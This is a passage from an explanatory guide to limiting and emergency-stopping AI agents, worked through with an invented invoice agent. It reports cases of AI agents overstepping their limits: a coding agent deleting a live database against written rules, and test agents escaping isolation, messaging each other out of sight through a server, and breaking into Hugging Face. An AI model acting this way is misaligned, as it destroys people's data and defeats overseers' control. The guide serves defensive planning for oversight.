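Separating the test database from the live one is the most important change, because it works whatever the model does. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but the software first flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The user can also restore the live database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on the Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

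People can still lose data through this process. According to the documentation, the software will drop a column's data if a user renames the column without confirming the change as a rename. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze, which had been Lemkin's original problem.

### The same gap in 2026

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Unlike Replit's users in 2025, PocketOS had a separate test environment, and its coding agent was working there. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

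When the agent ran into a problem with a credential, it used a token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Crane says that written rules forbade this. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. He calls the reply a confession, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The rule also referred to git, a program that manages versions of code, and did not mention databases.

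PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), saying that narrower tokens were available. It admits that the choice was unclear and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. By both accounts, PocketOS's token could delete live data.

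They also agree that Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no chance to undo it. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a program that sent the same request did not. The ordinary backups disappeared too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at car-rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

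| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Change nothing during the freeze | Run no destructive commands unless asked |
| What was technically possible | The agent could write to the live database while developing the app | A token for managing web addresses could delete live data |
| How the data came back | The user ran a rollback | The hosting company recovered it |
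| Main change afterwards | The agent cannot modify the live database | Users can undo deletions by programs for 48 hours |

In both cases, the agent's access allowed something that its instructions prohibited. Replit's main remedy, separating environments, would not have protected PocketOS, which already had separate environments but whose token gave access across them.

A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for deletions made by programs. The delay makes a deletion recoverable whichever credential an agent used, but it does not narrow an existing token's permissions, so the token might still let an agent change other things. Abdelwahab says Railway will review how it explains its access levels.

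The invented company should therefore run the invoice agent on a machine with no other credentials, and keep backups in an account the agent cannot reach. If the company delays payments so that people can cancel them, the delay should apply to payments prepared by software as well as those a clerk enters on screen.

### What the restrictions cost

Each refusal leaves work for a person. A clerk has to deal with every new supplier and every change of bank details, and phoning the supplier will often take longer than checking an invoice. If the supervisor has to cover for the clerk, these cases also leave less time for checking the agent's work.

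Narrow permissions can also cause mistakes. If the agent cannot read the list of suppliers in dispute, it may pay one of them. An owner who is worried about sensitive legal matters should let it read the names on the list but not the legal files.

After Replit separated development and production databases, one user in the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* said the change was "a little annoying" during active development and asked for the old arrangement back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would restore the conditions in which Lemkin's data disappeared.

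In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, an experienced user could not see how to change the type of a field that already held live data. The obstacle seems to have been a missing feature more than a security restriction, and Replit's documentation now describes a process for such changes. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user called meirelon kept repeating a deletion because the volume was still visible during the 48-hour delay. A clearer message would have prevented the confusion.

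These complaints suggest that people look for a way around a control when it blocks legitimate work with no explanation or alternative. In an accounts department, someone in a hurry might lend the agent a manager's login or split an invoice to keep each part under a limit. Because these are individual complaints, they do not show how often staff work around controls.

The owner can make this less tempting by making the safe route quick. A clerk could promise to deal with changed bank details by the end of the day. If the agent needs last year's records for the annual accounts, the owner could grant access that expires after a week, so that nobody has to remember to remove it. The owner can also use the log of refused requests to find which controls most often block valid invoices, and relax those first where someone can reverse the action. For example, the owner could let the agent prepare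 larger payments without giving it control over bank details or the release of money.

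## Emergency procedures for AI workers

Permissions and payment limits reduce the damage a faulty AI worker can do, but somebody still has to stop it. A company needs an emergency stop that works whether or not the AI worker follows instructions, and a procedure for deciding who may use the stop, what happens to work already under way, and when the AI worker may start again.

Suppose an update breaks the link between the accounts software and the delivery records, so every order appears to have arrived. The ten copies of the invoice agent start preparing payments for goods the company has not received. This triggers no controls, because the payments go to approved accounts, match their purchase orders and stay within the limits. The supervisor discovers the fault at ten o'clock, when the warehouse has no delivery note for an invoice in the random sample.

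### The emergency sequence

| Step | Who decides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the problem | Anyone | The supervisor finds a payment for goods that have not arrived |
| Declare an emergency | The supervisor, or whoever notices if the supervisor is away | One call alerts the owner, the finance manager and the IT engineer on duty |
| Stop new actions | The same person, without asking | The accounts software refuses all entries from the ten copies |
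| Remove access | The IT engineer | The engineer cancels the copies' credentials and, if they keep working, their network and model connections |
| Deal with actions already sent | The finance manager | The manager holds the five o'clock payment run |
| Preserve records | The IT engineer | The engineer saves the logs, instructions and memories before anyone changes them |
| Continue the work by other means | The owner | Clerks process urgent invoices by hand |
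| Tell those affected | The owner, with legal advice | The company contacts suppliers it will pay late |
| Find the cause | An investigator from outside the accounts department | The investigator traces the fault to the update |
| Requalify the agent | The owner | The agent repeats the tests that the repair could affect |
| Return to service | The owner and the finance manager together | One copy restarts, and the supervisor checks every entry |

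The supervisor must be free to stop the agent without asking permission because the copies handle 250 invoices an hour. If the supervisor spends 15 minutes looking for the owner, the copies prepare about 63 more payments, worth about £25,000 at an average of £400 each. Stopping the agent doesn't remove these payments from the queue, and the finance manager will send them to the bank at five o'clock unless somebody explains the problem.

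A false alarm does much less harm. Stopping for an hour delays 250 invoices, which the copies can process that evening. Clerks, the finance manager and the IT engineer should therefore all have the same right to stop the agent, much as British employees may stop work when they are in serious and imminent danger. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because the people who want the work done may underestimate what is still wrong.

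Gulf News reports that when one of OpenAI's most severe monitoring alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Staff who are still unsure by then should therefore pause it. Thirty minutes would be too long for the invoice agent, whose copies would handle another 125 invoices in that time.

The order of the steps can change with the time of day. At ten to five, holding the payment run is more urgent than cancelling the agent's credentials. The finance manager then has to sort the payments into those still in the queue, those the bank has received but may be able to stop, and those it has completed. Any emails the agent has sent need a similar check, since a supplier may already be acting on one.

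An engineer rushing to fix an agent can destroy evidence by restarting it. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, advises firms that retire an agent to deactivate it without removing it, and to archive its prompts, reference articles and safeguards (IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*). The same steps make sense in an emergency, because the investigator needs the agent as it was at the time of the incident, including the model version and anything its copies had written to memory.

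In this example the agent did nothing unusual, so an investigator who examined only its instructions would find no fault. Its old qualification tests would not reveal the problem either, because the simulated delivery records always worked. The owner should add a test case with a broken link before the agent returns to work. Even one copy processes 25 invoices an hour, which is faster than the supervisor can check them, so the company would have to slow it to 15.

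### Levels of stopping

Stopping all ten copies is right for a fault they share, but a smaller problem may need less.

| What people stop | A fault it suits | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | A bad note in that copy's own memory | The other nine copies |
| One permission | Misleading emails to suppliers, while entries are correct | All ten copies enter invoices but cannot send email |
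| All copies | A broken delivery link or faulty shared instructions | Payments in the queue, and other systems that use the same model |
| The connection to the model | Copies that keep working after the order to stop, or that nobody can find | Scripts the agent has already scheduled, and commands it has already sent |

If the supervisor pauses one of the ten copies and the others turn out to have the same fault, those nine will handle 225 invoices in the next hour. When the cause is unclear, it is safer to stop all ten and then restart the unaffected ones.

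Cutting off an AI worker's access to its model can stop other systems too. The model usually runs on a supplier's computers, and the company reaches it with a key. If the customer-service chatbot uses the same key, cancelling that key also stops the chatbot. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends a separate key for each agent, which would avoid this.

IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to stop AI embedded in office software. The invented company should settle this before it signs the contract, because the AI could keep processing 250 invoices an hour while staff wait on the phone for the vendor's help desk. TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider intervention capabilities in their vendor contracts, even before any law requires them.

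Some critics want companies to rely on the narrower levels. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down because of one agent would do more harm than the agent. The executive would rather companies knew which credentials and network paths each agent can use, and revoked those. This is good advice for a company with an accurate record of its agents' access, but a company without one may have to stop more than it would like.

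### Knight Capital and the trading rules

Stock-market firms have dealt with fast automated errors for much longer than companies have used AI agents. In July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, an American broker, copied new order-routing software to seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held obsolete code. When the market opened on 1 August, that code kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

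The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in 2013. It found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedures for such an incident, so staff tried to diagnose the fault while orders were still going out. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there as well.

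An accounts department could make the mistake of editing an invoice agent's instructions while the agent is still preparing payments. Staff should stop the agent before they try to repair it.

The SEC's market access rule, already in force in 2012, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be errors. Knight broke this rule, so the case does not show that such limits fail when firms apply them properly. European Union rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, also require firms to apply limits on price, value and volume before orders reach the market. A trading firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader or client, responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must always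 be able to contact someone with access to the kill function.

The invented company can copy most of this. It can set payment limits in software, identify the copy behind each payment, and make sure that someone who can stop the agent is always available. The European definition of a kill function is especially useful because it covers orders already waiting at an exchange. For the invoice agent, a single command would similarly block new entries and hold everything the copies have already queued for payment.

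An AI worker's other actions are harder to cancel. An exchange has standard messages for cancelling an order and reporting whether the cancellation has gone through, but an email to a supplier has no equivalent.

### How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber security skills left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline of the response.

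| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised server offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
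| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work involving the family of research models |
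| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down |

OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, but the staff on call decided against it. They had already linked the alert to agents using a server as an improvised message board. A stop that day might not have prevented the later attack, which involved further tests and a different weakness. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

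On 5 July, OpenAI responded in the right order, disconnecting the server, keeping the evidence and removing the agents' access. But it resumed testing two days later, having repaired the server without finding out enough about how the agents had come to compromise it. It had blocked the routes it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the significance of agents communicating with each other. On 8 July, agents found another way to exchange messages.

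On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. OpenAI did not yet know of any connection with Hugging Face, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems during those hours. The invoice agent would have handled about 1,390 invoices in that time. The version discovered on 29 July shows that an organisation also has to know an agent is running before it can shut it down.

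The UK's AI Security Institute responded faster once it had detected the unsanctioned actions in its own test. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The comparison is rough because the two organisations were dealing with different systems and alerts.

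Hugging Face had to respond to an attack by agents without knowing they were OpenAI's, so it could not have asked OpenAI to stop them on the first day. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion.

Most public information about the response comes from OpenAI, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision on 27 June and the delay on 19 July.

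OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, according to severity, and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a return to service. It has said that models will return one workload at a time, with monitoring and restricted network access. It took a similar approach earlier with an internal model for long-running tasks, which it paused and later brought back for limited use.

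In another OpenAI case, the longest delay was in telling those affected. An agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of this until 10 September, 84 days later. Such a delay may combine slow detection with slow notification. These have different remedies, so the invented company should record the times of detection and notification separately.

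### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the advice to recent incidents, including the AI Security Institute's test, in which researchers counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs.

Turner quotes the NCSC's recommendation that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately. The NCSC says that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

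Ending an AI worker's process halts one copy, but other software may restart it. Cutting its network connection keeps its commands from reaching the accounts system or a supplier. Cutting off its access to the model stops it from planning anything new, though a script it wrote earlier may keep running. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises separating, where possible, the agents, their supporting systems and the service that runs the model. This should make it easier to disconnect one of them without the others.

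Two other recommendations could speed up the response. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments with autonomous agents during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by putting identifying information in the agents' messages. The invoice agent's emails could include the supervisor's telephone number so that a puzzled supplier can report a problem.

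Under earlier, stricter NCSC guidance, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The invented company therefore has to prove its emergency stop works before giving the invoice agent access to live accounts.

### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether an organisation can shut down its AI agents. As Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains, the organisation tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. It must test agents while they are working together, because testing them one at a time would not reveal what they can do together. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 1,200 agents that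 were supposed to work separately had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a message waiting to go to a contractor and a queued account update. Halfway through, someone withdraws the agent's permission. Rather than relying on a green dashboard light alone, people then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent had delegated have ended, and the logs recorded what happened.

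The company could run all ten copies of the invoice agent at full speed in the simulated accounts system. One copy would have started a subordinate agent (a second agent that does part of its task) to chase missing delivery notes. The pass marks below are invented.

| Criterion | How to measure it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last action | From the order to stop until the last entry in the accounts software's log | One minute, or about four invoices |
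| Access removed | Try each copy's credentials from another machine | Every system refuses them within five minutes |
| Subordinate agents stopped | Compare the register of agents with the programs actually running | None running, and none restarted an hour later |
| Work recovered | Trace every invoice that was in progress | Staff know the state of each one, and clerks finish the urgent ones that day |

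Timing for the first criterion must continue until the last action, because a copy can acknowledge a stop order and still finish the entry it is working on. One drill should include a copy that the testers have set up to ignore the order, because an emergency stop must also work on copies that do not obey.

The system that stops the agent also needs protection from the agent. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that organisations should assume models may attack the controls, and should use several independent controls. The invoice agent should therefore have no access to the account that cancels its credentials.

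Some drills should be unannounced and held at awkward times, such as a Friday afternoon when the supervisor is on leave. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, recommends role-based training that uses AI-related situations staff may meet in their jobs. A clerk might practise stopping the copies, while the finance manager practises finding and holding the copies' payments.

Drills are better at finding particular faults than at proving that the stop is reliable. Ten successful drills in a row could still occur with a failure rate of about 26 per cent, by the same reasoning that applies to clean invoices. The company should repeat the drill whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because each tool is another place where an action may be waiting to run.

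### Shutdown bills and incident reports

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some of the largest AI companies to be able, in an emergency, to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

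After a serious incident, the department could order a company to act. The company would carry out the order itself, so the government would have no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

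The bill covers an AI system if it cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

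The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. A draft with the same exclusion is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what had happened, although Anadolu Agency calls the breach the bill's immediate catalyst. Congress could close the testing gap by covering tests that affect outsiders.

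Other proposals have also made slow progress. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem eager to act on AI, but it is still unclear how they will do so, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The British government rejected an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have created a "kill switch", arguing that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

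Duties to report incidents may matter sooner to most organisations. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. Another American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents and would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents promptly.

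A wrong payment would trigger none of these duties for the invented company. But if the invoice agent sent a self-employed supplier's bank details to a stranger, UK data protection law would normally require the company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the disclosure was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The owner should write this deadline into the procedure, because staff busy repairing the agent may forget it.

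### When stopping does harm

Stopping an AI worker can harm people who depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt companies' workflows overnight. An order to a model's developer could therefore halt an invoice agent that was working properly. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models.

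A short stop in invoice processing does modest harm. If the supervisor and two clerks can each process 120 invoices a day by hand, together they can handle 360, or 18 per cent of the usual number. If 200 of the day's invoices are urgent, they can finish those in under five hours and leave the rest until the agent returns. After five days, though, the backlog would be 8,200 invoices, and the agent's ten copies would need just over four extra eight-hour shifts to clear it.

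A fixed script for exact matches would reduce the backlog and keep working if the model became unavailable. But in the example with the broken delivery link, the script would read the same false records as the agent and approve the same payments. Clerks looking at the same screen could make the same mistake unless they telephoned the warehouse or read the paper delivery notes. A fallback therefore needs a check for whatever caused the emergency.

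For some jobs, stopping an AI worker abruptly could be more dangerous than letting it continue with fewer permissions. If an AI worker schedules lift repairs, stopping it might leave urgent faults unrepaired while lifts remain in use. Its owner should decide beforehand what a safe state is, perhaps keeping the current schedule, blocking changes and having an engineer take urgent calls. The owner also needs to know which services depend on the AI worker. Bourgault recommends reviewing an agent's last 60 days of activity before withdrawing it, because its real uses may differ from what the company assumes. The same review would also help the owner prepare for an emergency.

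A second objection is that there may be nobody left who can do the work. Clerks leave, passwords expire, and people forget which suppliers send confusing bills. Even if the supervisor still processes some invoices by hand each week, this does not show that three people can cope with 200 urgent ones. The company could find out by turning the agent off for half a day each quarter. If staff cannot keep up, it can train more clerks, arrange temporary help or give the agent a smaller share of the work.

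These preparations cost money, and a company that introduced an agent to save on staff may resent paying for people it seldom needs. But without the preparations, a supervisor who expects the emergency stop to bring the whole department to a standstill may wait for proof of a problem while the agent goes on preparing about four payments a minute. Knowing that urgent invoices will still go out makes it easier for the supervisor to stop the agent at the first sign of trouble.
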